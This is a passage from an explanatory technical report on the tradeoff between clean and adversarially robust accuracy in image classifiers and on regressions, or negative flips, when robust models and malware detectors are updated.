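| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

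Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 have an approximate one, all of them on the CIFAR tracks. Bunzel used a related design as a proxy when nobody had published a standard accuracy for the model's own design. For example, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a popular design for robust models, is the shallower and narrower WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the three CIFAR gaps become 7.92, 4.04 and 13.96 points, but the CIFAR-100 figure is then based on just ten models.

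About a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR tracks were trained on extra data, so the gap between them and a standard model trained on the same data may be larger. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more believable because they are consistent with the leaderboard's entries.

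An average over many years of models says little about what someone could deploy today. The most robust entry on each track does better:

| Track | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 |

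All four are versions of MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training. An attack tailored to MeanSparse lowered the first robust accuracy by about two points, so the other three may also be somewhat too high. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so these results are the best on that leaderboard but may have been surpassed since.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed, though not steadily. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56%, 25 points below the best standard model of the time. By 2024 the mean was 77.35% and the gap was 14 points. On CIFAR-10 the gap fell from 12 points in 2019 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024.

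These averages don't show which of the three explanations is right. The two CIFAR-10 tracks use the same pictures, and the average gap is twice as large for the ℓ∞ budget as for the ℓ2 budget, so the choice of budget clearly matters, but all three views predict that. The two ℓ∞ CIFAR tracks have the same budget, picture size and number of training pictures (50,000), but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. Its much larger gap could come from a shortage of examples per class. It could also come from finer distinctions between classes, which would make faint features more important (the data view) and make it easier for a permitted change to turn one class into another (the budget view). A better test keeps the pictures and the budget fixed and changes only the training.

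### Generated training images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) came close to that test in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture emerges. The model had learned only from CIFAR-10's training pictures. It generated new pictures for each class, so each one came with a label.

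For their sets of one million, they generated five million pictures and kept the fifth that a standard network scored highest in each class. Larger sets included every generated picture. They then trained networks with TRADES at weight 5, filling each batch with a fixed mixture of real and generated pictures. The number of training steps stayed the same however many pictures they had generated, so a network with a larger set saw more variety without training for longer. With WideResNet-28-10, a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, the results were:

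| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Training with a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9 points. These gains are too large to be due to chance, since five repeated runs with a million images varied by only about 0.15 points.

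The last column shows how the extra generated images help. Without them, robust accuracy on the test images peaked early in training and then fell by 9 points, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. By the end, the gap was almost 60 points. This robust overfitting disappeared with half a million or more generated images.

The quality of the generated pictures also mattered. Researchers often measure it with FID, which scores how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. A million pictures made in 5 steps each had an FID of 35.54, and the network trained on them reached 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. When the generator took 20 steps, FID fell to 1.82, clean accuracy rose to 91.12%, and robust accuracy rose to 63.35%.

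A network of this size gained little from more than a million images unless it also trained for longer. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy after longer training on 50 million images. The previous best robust model without outside data had 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy.

These results favour the training view. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, although the generator was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs and the budget hadn't changed. Much of the apparent loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was therefore avoidable without new photographs. Generated pictures might also improve ordinary training, so the gap may have shrunk by less than the full 6.6 points.

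On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, generated images help most when the generator has learned from more than the training set. Images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. This is consistent with a shortage of data causing much of the loss in accuracy.

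The tradeoff remained with a million generated images. Raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. By the break-even calculation, that change is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 57% of the inputs. Raising the weight further, to 8, lowered clean accuracy to 90.25% and didn't improve robustness.

### How far scale can go

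If more pictures and bigger networks help this much, perhaps enough of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where that road leads. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The terms containing N and D shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on FID so that the formula could also predict results for generators better than any that exist. The formula accurately predicted results for two sets of generated pictures that they had left out of the fitting.

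The formula indicated that Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 was too large for the computation they spent training it. With the same computation, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Another network, trained without real photographs, reached 93.27% and 71.7%. The most accurate network reached 93.68% and 73.71% but used far more computation.

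Even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Getting close to that would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. That is some 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong in detail, but it strongly suggests that scale alone is an impractical way to close the gap.

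A predicted limit below 100% doesn't prove the data view, because the formula describes one family of networks trained with one method, and another design or loss could have a lower E. The limit could also come from the attack, if some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked the last possibility using the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people labelled the altered versions, said whether their confidence was high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, also labelled the altered versions. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid.

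Most of the invalid pictures were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class. The other 39% were deceptive, meaning that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

If people classified all the other 7,371 altered test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicts. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%. Neither figure is comparable to the network's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network rather than the people or GPT-4. Only three people took part, all members of the research team, and they may have been unusually good at the task or unusually ready to see a problem with the benchmark.

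Still, this is the best evidence for the budget view at 8/255. The user study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had suggested that changes of 8/255 were safely below the size that fools people, but whether a change fools people also depends on how the picture is altered. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and others that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on standard ones, so the problem probably grows as networks improve.

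The invalid pictures make up 28% of the network's errors under attack. In the other 1,902 errors, at least some of the labellers could still recognise the original class, so many of the network's mistakes are real. With the invalid pictures removed, its robust accuracy is 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

All this concerns robust accuracy. Invalid pictures would lower clean accuracy only if they appeared in training, where the network would learn wrong labels from them. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that attacks used in training do produce such pictures, but they didn't measure how much this lowers clean accuracy.

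### Mixing a robust network with a standard one

It's also possible to regain clean accuracy without training anything. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, ran a robust network and a standard network on the same picture and combined their answers. If h is the robust network's list of label probabilities and g the standard network's, the mixture gives label i the probability

$$f_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

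with α between ½ and 1. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much surer of their correct answers than of their mistakes, and this remains true under attack. A standard network under attack is often extremely sure of a wrong answer. Bai and colleagues therefore ignore the standard network's confidence and set g to 1 for the label it chooses and 0 for the rest.

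The mixture then predicts the robust network's first choice whenever the robust network gives that label a probability more than (1 − α)/α above that of every other label. The CIFAR-100 experiments used α = 0.986, so the required lead is 0.014. Suppose the robust network gives "otter" 0.40 and "seal" 0.39, and the standard network predicts "seal". Otter gets 0.986 × 0.40 ≈ 0.394 and seal gets 0.014 + 0.986 × 0.39 ≈ 0.399, so the mixture predicts "seal". If the robust network had given seal only 0.30, the mixture would have predicted "otter" by a wide margin.

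For this to work well, the robust network's narrow leads should be as narrow as possible and its wide leads wide. Bai and colleagues arrange this by transforming its raw scores before they become probabilities. They first standardise the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each standardised score z then becomes

$$s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c)$$

GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. With the CIFAR-100 settings (s = 0.612, c = −2.14, p = 3.57), a score of 6 becomes about 76, and a score of 3 becomes about 0.16. A search over 512 combinations of s, p and c finds the one that best exposes the robust network's mistakes on clean pictures. For each combination, the search sets α so that the robust network keeps a large enough lead on 98.5% of the attacked pictures it gets right (99%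 for ImageNet).

In each cell, clean accuracy comes first and robust accuracy second:

| Dataset | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0.00% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0.00% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0.00% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. The robust network alone would be the better choice only if attackers altered more than 90% of the inputs. The mixture needs more computation for every prediction, about 25% more than the robust network on CIFAR-10 and twice as much as the robust network on ImageNet.

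The robustness of a defence like this needs careful checking, because replacing probabilities with 1s and 0s removes the gradient that most attacks follow. Bai and colleagues built a smooth copy of the mixture and let AutoAttack use the copy's gradients. With the full copy, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 41.80%, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no additional vulnerable images. When they left out the part of the copy that bypasses the score transformation, robust accuracy was 42.97% and Square Attack found 12 additional vulnerable images, which suggests that the 41.80% figure is sound.

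The result counts against a strong form of the data view. In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust feature is always a clear +1 or −1, so a classifier has to choose between it and the fragile features. The robust networks behave in a more graded way on photographs. When such a network is unsure, and particularly when it's wrong even without an attack, it has little or no robustness to lose on that picture. The standard network can then use fragile features to correct the answer with almost no loss of robustness. Many of the robust network's clean errors were evidently not necessary for its robustness.

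But some of the mixture's improvement comes from extra data, because its standard networks learned from large outside datasets. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is still 8.3 points below that of its standard network alone.

### Two training methods from 2026

Generated data, scaling and mixing had set the records by 2024. Two papers from 2026 returned to the training procedure to look for waste, one in the images and the other in the weights.

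In *Robust Alignment*, published in April, Wang and colleagues built a method on their finding that much smaller perturbations are enough for pictures close to the decision boundary. They argue that adversarial training treats a perturbation purely as noise to ignore. In their view, only the final label should have to stay the same, while the network's internal description of the picture should be free to change with the picture, ideally in proportion to the perturbation.

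Networks can't train on that ideal directly, so the method approximates it:

1. Attack each training picture at 8/255. If the network gets the clean picture right but fails at 0.8/255, train on the weaker perturbation instead.
2. Make two ordinary variants of the picture, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attack each variant.
3. Blend the two attacked variants in a random proportion, and blend the network's predictions for the two unattacked variants in the same proportion.
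4. Penalise the difference between the network's prediction for the blended picture and the blended predictions. This step applies only to pictures that the network gets right without an attack.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% for plain adversarial training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.94%. On CIFAR-100, the same network's clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.53%, and its robust accuracy rose from 25.02% to 25.65%. But with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy didn't improve.

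These results are averages over three runs, and the improvements are small. An earlier method that also rewards consistency between variants, but without the blending, had already reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new method's lead over it is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper's summary also makes the improvements look larger, because it uses the better of two versions of the method for each measure. The second version is often more robust, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 79.70%.

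The finding favours the training view, since both accuracies rose with the same data and the same test budget. It also partly supports the budget view, because the smaller perturbations work much like the individual budgets of Balaji and colleagues. But extra data seems to have a larger effect. *Robust Alignment* brought a WideResNet-28-10 to 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while three years earlier the same design had reached 91.12% and 63.35% with a million generated images. The earlier network also trained for longer, but most of its advantage probably comes from the images.

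In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) studied which of a network's weights adversarial training needs to change. They started with ViT-B, an image network with 85.2 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. With ordinary training, it is 96.26% accurate on CIFAR-10. When they trained it adversarially and added up the size of each weight's gradient, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total.

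Their method does one pass of adversarial training to find those weights, freezes all the others at their original values, and then trains only the selected ones. In symbols, each update is

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^t)\big)$$

where η is the step size and m is a list with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for each frozen one. The search covers only the network's main weight matrices, so the method updates 3.1 million weights, or 3.6% of the whole network.

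The choice of weights strongly affects both clean and robust accuracy. Training on weights chosen by their adversarial gradients gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Choosing the same number of weights by their gradients on clean images gave 54.33% and 25.36%, and choosing them at random gave 52.32% and 11.92%.

For the tradeoff, the idea is promising: if robustness needs only a few weights, leaving the rest alone might preserve what the network knows about ordinary pictures. The experiments mostly say otherwise:

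| Share of weights selected | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51% | 40.82% |
| 5% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| 7% | 82.66% | 41.68% |
| All | 85.04% | 41.16% |

Training only 5% of the weights gives as much robustness as training all of them, but it lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On a smaller ViT and a Swin-B, it lowered both robust and clean accuracy. Needless changes to the pretrained weights are therefore unlikely to be why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. If anything, the network has to adjust its other weights to recover some of the loss.

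The exception was training with TRADES instead of the plain adversarial loss. Sparse training reached 87.00% clean accuracy and 41.04% robust accuracy, compared with 86.24% and 41.38% for full training. Its clean accuracy was still more than nine points below the ordinarily trained network's 96.26%, and the paper says the method doesn't eliminate the tradeoff. The method's clearer benefit is a 15% reduction in peak memory, from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, though it saves no time.

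Sparse training did not protect clean accuracy, which rules out one particular inefficiency as the cause of the loss. The remaining nine points could still come from the pictures, the budget or some other flaw in the training. The network learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, and the experiments with generated pictures give good reason to think that more data would recover part of the loss.

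## Why a more robust update can still lose robustness

More data, larger networks and better training have raised clean and robust accuracy together, so anyone who runs a robust classifier will eventually have a reason to replace it. The new model can be more robust overall but still be vulnerable on inputs where the old one was robust. If 6% of inputs lose robustness and another 7% gain it, a leaderboard will show only a one-point improvement.

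Whether that is a good update depends on the standard. One standard requires only that the average doesn't fall, while a stricter one requires the new model to handle every input the old one handled.

### The case for each standard

The average is the right measure if all mistakes are equally harmful and future inputs resemble the test set. The expected number of mistakes then depends only on the error rate, and a correction on one picture fully makes up for a new mistake on another. The stricter standard can also block good updates. Copying the old model avoids new mistakes but corrects none of the old ones, as Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, describes a dilemma at the security firm FireEye, where a malware detector is vulnerable to new threats if nobody retrains it, but retraining may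 bring back old weaknesses.

The argument for the stricter standard is that people and software adapt to a model's particular mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she follows its wrong advice because she still trusts it for them.

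They tested the idea in a game where paid online workers decided whether objects were defective. A worker could accept an AI system's recommendation or have the game work out the right answer, which earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The system was right 80% of the time and failed on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares, which workers could learn to recognise.

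Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85%. Workers earned more than they would have without the update if the system's remaining errors were all of the old kind (only *small* blue squares, say), but less if it failed on objects for which they had learned to trust its answers. Part of this loss was temporary, since earnings levelled out again as workers learned the new pattern of errors. The game is artificial, but the mechanism is plausible wherever someone checks only some of a model's answers.

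Software that relies on a model's scores can't adjust by itself when the model changes. Krisiloff imagines a filter that raises an alarm if a model gives a web address a probability above 0.9 of being malicious, or above 0.5 if the address is also on a blacklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, someone may have to adjust both thresholds, even if the model has become more accurate.

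Bansal and colleagues state the strict standard formally. An update is globally compatible if the new model is right on every input on which the old model was right:

$$\forall x:\quad \hat y_{\text{old}}(x)=y \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y_{\text{new}}(x)=y$$

They call this rule a nice ideal that is difficult to satisfy in practice. In their experiments on three prediction tasks, developers could avoid some new errors with little loss of performance, but high compatibility made the new model perform worse. It is therefore more useful to measure how many inputs break the rule.

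### Negative flips

Yan and colleagues call an input a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new model gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs among all N test inputs:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is the reverse, a mistake by the old model that the new model corrects, and PFR is the share of positive flips.

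Every input that the old model gets right is either right under both models or a negative flip. Every input that the new model gets right is either right under both or a positive flip. Subtracting one from the other removes the inputs that both get right, which leaves

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}$$

A one-point improvement in accuracy may come from 1% positive flips and no negative flips, or from 11% positive flips and 10% negative flips. The two models' accuracies can be the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing the models' answers on each input.

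Some researchers divide by the number of inputs that the old model got right, which gives a higher figure. Sheng and Lu (2026) do this for language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, and also find negative flips in updates that raise average accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the complement of this figure, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps. When they retrained a simple model for predicting hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved, but it kept only 40% of the earlier model's correct answers.

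Flips can occur even when the data and design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but on 10.4% of the pictures one was right and the other wrong. Because the accuracies are equal, half of these differences go each way, so replacing one copy with the other causes about 5.2% negative flips without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 still caused 3% negative flips.

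The reason is that ordinary training minimizes an average. Many settings of the weights give almost the same average error with different mistakes, and chance determines which of them a training run finds. To compare flip rates between models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide by the rate that unrelated mistakes would produce:

$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}\times(1-\text{Acc}_{\text{new}})}$$

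If the two copies of ResNet-152 made unrelated mistakes, the rate would be 0.783 × 0.217, or 17.0%. The actual rate is 5.2%, about 31% of that, so the copies share many of their mistakes, presumably on the hardest pictures, but far from all.

### Flips under attack

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, carried the idea over to robustness. A robustness negative flip is an input on which no attack within the budget beat the old model but one beats the new model. Over m test inputs, the rate is

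$$\text{RNFR} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_j')=y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat y_{\text{new}}(x_j'')\neq y_j\big]$$

The changes x′ and x″ differ because the first is the most damaging one that an attack finds against the old model, and the second is the most damaging one it finds against the new model. The tester therefore has to run the attack separately on each model.

Suppose an input is the number 120, and an attacker can change it by up to 8, to anything from 112 to 128. The old model labels everything from 105 to 130 correctly, so it resists every attack. The new model labels a wider range correctly, from 115 to 150, but an attacker can beat it by lowering the number to 112. The strongest attack on the old model raises the number to 128, because the model's upper boundary is nearer to 120 than its lower one. The new model labels 128 correctly, so a tester who tried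 only that saved attack would miss the new vulnerability.

The identity also holds with robust accuracy in place of clean accuracy. If the old model resisted every attack on an input and the new model misclassifies it even without an attack, the input counts as both kinds of flip. Angioni and colleagues describe such cases as very rare.

### Replacing one robust model with another

To measure how common these flips are, Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and ranked them from M1 (least robust) to M7 (most robust). They simulated an update by replacing one model with another, without further training, for all 42 ordered pairs. They measured robustness on 2,000 test images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using 50 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

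Every replacement caused flips. Even when the new model was the more robust of the two, it lost robustness on roughly 2% to 6% of the pictures. In 14 of the pairs the new model improved both clean and robust accuracy, and the paper gives exact figures for the ten of these with the most robustness flips. The identity turns them into counts of pictures, shown here for five of the ten:

| Update | Robust error, old to new | Lost robustness | Gained robustness | Loss as a share of pictures the old model resisted |
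|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 41.55% to 40.65% | 126 | 144 | 10.8% |
| M4 to M5 | 40.90% to 40.65% | 109 | 114 | 9.2% |
| M2 to M3 | 44.05% to 41.55% | 103 | 153 | 9.2% |
| M5 to M7 | 40.65% to 36.70% | 99 | 178 | 8.3% |
| M1 to M7 | 44.15% to 36.70% | 65 | 214 | 5.8% |

In the update from M3 to M5, the number of pictures on which an attack succeeds fell from 831 to 813, a net gain of 18 that is small enough to be chance. The new model lost robustness on 126 pictures, a flip rate of 6.30%, so it must have gained robustness on 144 others. Those 126 are about 11% of the 1,169 pictures on which the old model had resisted attacks. Clean error also fell, from 14.66% to 12.89%, so both averages improved despite 3.34% ordinary negative flips.

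An attacker can save the pictures on which every attack on M3 failed and try them again after the update. With 20 such pictures, if the flips are independent, the chance that an attack now succeeds on at least one is 1 − 0.892²⁰, or about 90%. This ability to retry is the strongest reason to care about individual inputs in security.

Robustness flips are almost twice as common as ordinary flips in this update, probably mainly because robust errors are more numerous. If failures were unrelated, the robustness flip rate would be 0.5845 × 0.4065, or 23.8%. The actual rate, 6.30%, is about 27% of that. The same calculation for ordinary flips gives about 30%, close to the figure for the two copies of ResNet-152. These relative rates don't support the idea that robustness is especially unstable.

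Different research groups built the seven models, though, so they are not successive versions of one product, and their order has little to do with their age. M3 comes from a 2020 paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter, M5 comes from a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, and M7 is the 2019 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled pictures. An engineer who continued training the existing model might cause fewer flips. But ResNet-152 had many flips with the same design and data, so keeping both the same doesn't guarantee a consistent model.

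The attack also adds some uncertainty, because a weak one can make the measured flip rate too high or too low, whereas it can only overstate robust accuracy. If it misses a change that would fool the old model but finds one that fools the new model, a flip is counted even though there was no robustness to lose. A real flip goes uncounted if the attack misses a change that would fool the new model. Angioni and colleagues used only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the count of 126 is an estimate, but it would take a great many misses to account for flips in all 42 replacements.

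### Flips that the tradeoff forces

Nothing in the averages made the flips from M3 to M5 necessary. A model could in principle have gained 18 pictures and lost none. It's different when an update lowers robust accuracy, as it may when a developer wants to regain clean accuracy. Positive flips can't be fewer than zero, so the identity gives a minimum:

$$\text{RNFR} \;\ge\; \text{RobAcc}_{\text{old}} - \text{RobAcc}_{\text{new}}$$

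Zhang and colleagues trained one small TRADES network at weight 1 and another at weight 5. The weight-1 network is 5.3 points more accurate on clean pictures, but its robust accuracy is 5.96 points lower. Replacing the weight-5 network with the weight-1 network therefore causes robustness flips on at least 5.96% of the test pictures, or 12% of those that the weight-5 network classified correctly under attack. The true share is probably higher, because separate training runs produce flips in both directions and 5.96 points is only the net loss.

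In the invented distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the tradeoff itself sets the minimum. Let the old model use only the first feature, which gives it a robust accuracy of p. Their theorem caps the robust accuracy of any new model with clean error δ at pδ/(1−p). Putting both into the inequality gives

$$\text{RNFR} \;\ge\; p - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, this minimum loss is 0.95 − 19δ. An update that reaches 96% clean accuracy has a δ of 0.04, so it must lose robustness on at least 19% of inputs. At 99% clean accuracy, the minimum is 76% of inputs, which is four-fifths of those on which the old model was robust. Each additional percentage point of clean accuracy raises the minimum by 19 points, whatever the training method.

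Checking for ordinary negative flips would not reveal the problem. Suppose the new model is the classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features. The old model is right and the new one wrong on only about 0.13% of ordinary inputs, so the update looks excellent by both standards, even though it loses nearly all of the old model's robustness.

Photographs force flips in this way only to the extent that the data view is right about them. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training data raised both clean and robust accuracy, and an update that does this has no forced minimum number of flips. The minimum applies to updates that trade robustness for clean accuracy, whatever causes the tradeoff.

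### Regression in malware detectors

Malware detectors need frequent updates because malware keeps changing. Krisiloff simulated an update with EMBER, a public collection of 1.1 million Windows program files from 2017. He trained a detector on files from January to August, then retrained it after adding the September and October files it had misclassified. On the November and December files, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the retrained detector made 246 new errors, on 0.12% of the files. The net gain of 0.23 points means the update corrected old errors on about 0.35% of the files, roughly three for each new error.

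Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, followed detectors through many updates and found more flips. To represent the passage of time, they divided two of their datasets into three-month periods and updated the detector on each in turn. ELSA contains 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious, and TESSERACT contains about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018. After each update, they compared the new version with the previous one on held-out apps from the current and earlier periods.

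The updates used continual learning, a family of methods for training on new data without access to all the old data. These methods try to limit forgetting, which is a fall in average performance on old data. If the previous version was the best so far and accuracy is the measure, the flip identity gives

$$\text{forgetting} = \text{NFR} - \text{PFR}$$

Regression is only the first term. If an update makes a detector miss three old malicious apps that it used to catch, and catch three others that it used to miss, forgetting is zero, but regression still includes the three newly missed apps.

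Across the continual-learning methods, Ghiani and colleagues report that up to 3% to 6% of malware regressed after an update. The type of detector made a large difference, as did access to old data. These are the average shares of malicious apps in ELSA that flipped:

| Detector | Trained on new data only | Trained on all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 3.17% | 1.16% |
| Linear classifier | 6.13% | 2.38% |
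| Convolutional network | 7.08% | 2.91% |

(The formula divides by all the malware tested. As a share of the malware that the old version had detected, the rates are somewhat higher.)

Training on all the data, old and new, reduces flips by about 60%, but it soon becomes impractical because there is so much new malware. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus products, sees around 450,000 new samples a day. Limiting forgetting did not reliably limit regression either. With the small network, three of the five continual-learning methods had slightly higher flip rates on ELSA than training on new data alone, although the differences are well within the variation between results.

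Legitimate apps flipped much less often, at 0.48% for the small network trained only on new data. But ELSA has nine legitimate apps for every malicious one, so even that rate produced more new false alarms than newly missed threats.

The flip rate was even higher when the detector had to learn new categories. The third dataset, AZ-Class, contains 100 malware families, and each update added ten. A detector that kept 1,000 old examples for retraining had an average flip rate of 7.74%, compared with 1.52% for one trained on all the data so far. This fits the observation in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) that negative flips in classification are most likely when the number of classes grows.

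Ghiani and colleagues argue that these flips matter even if an antivirus company keeps signatures of every malicious file it has caught, because signatures fail when a file is slightly modified. A small number of Android malware families also dominate for years, and new variants keep appearing, so a detector that no longer recognises an old sample may also miss others from the same family. Ghiani and colleagues accept that where malware quickly becomes obsolete, performance on new samples may matter more than consistency on old ones.

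Regression also occurs in deployed products. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) submitted 28,875 malicious files and web pages to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and rescanned newly discovered samples every day for 30 days. Every product at some point stopped detecting samples it had detected before. Antivirus products combine signatures, hand-written rules and machine learning, so the study can't show how often a retrained model was responsible.

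All these malware figures concern ordinary flips. The researchers tested programs as they found them and didn't search for the change that would best evade each new version, so the figures don't measure robustness to optimised perturbations. Angioni and colleagues expect robustness flips in malware and spam detectors too, but their experiments cover only images.

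## Training an update to keep what the old model resisted

Developers can train a new model to keep the old one's correct answers by using distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs of another. Distillation prevents many of the flips in clean accuracy, though it sometimes raises the error rate slightly. The method designed to prevent flips in robustness has so far prevented hardly any.

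### Copying the old model where it was right

Yan and colleagues call their method positive-congruent training. The new model learns from the true labels as usual, but the loss also penalizes it for moving away from the old model's outputs. The penalty, called focal distillation, is heavier on pictures that the old model labels correctly:

$$\sum_i \Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb 1[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i]\big)\; D\big(f(x_i), f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

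Here f(x) is the list of scores the new model gives the classes before turning them into probabilities. D is half the squared distance between the old and new models' lists. The weight α applies to every training picture, β adds to it where the old model is right, and λ scales the whole penalty.

Suppose the old model scores a picture 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and the new model scores it 3, 2 and 0. Then D = ½(1 + 1) = 1. With λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty is 6 if the picture shows a cat and 1 if it shows a dog.

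To test the weights, Yan and colleagues trained the same design, ResNet-18, more than once on ImageNet. The old model had an error rate of 30.24%, and the new one did as follows:

| α | β | Error of the new model | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

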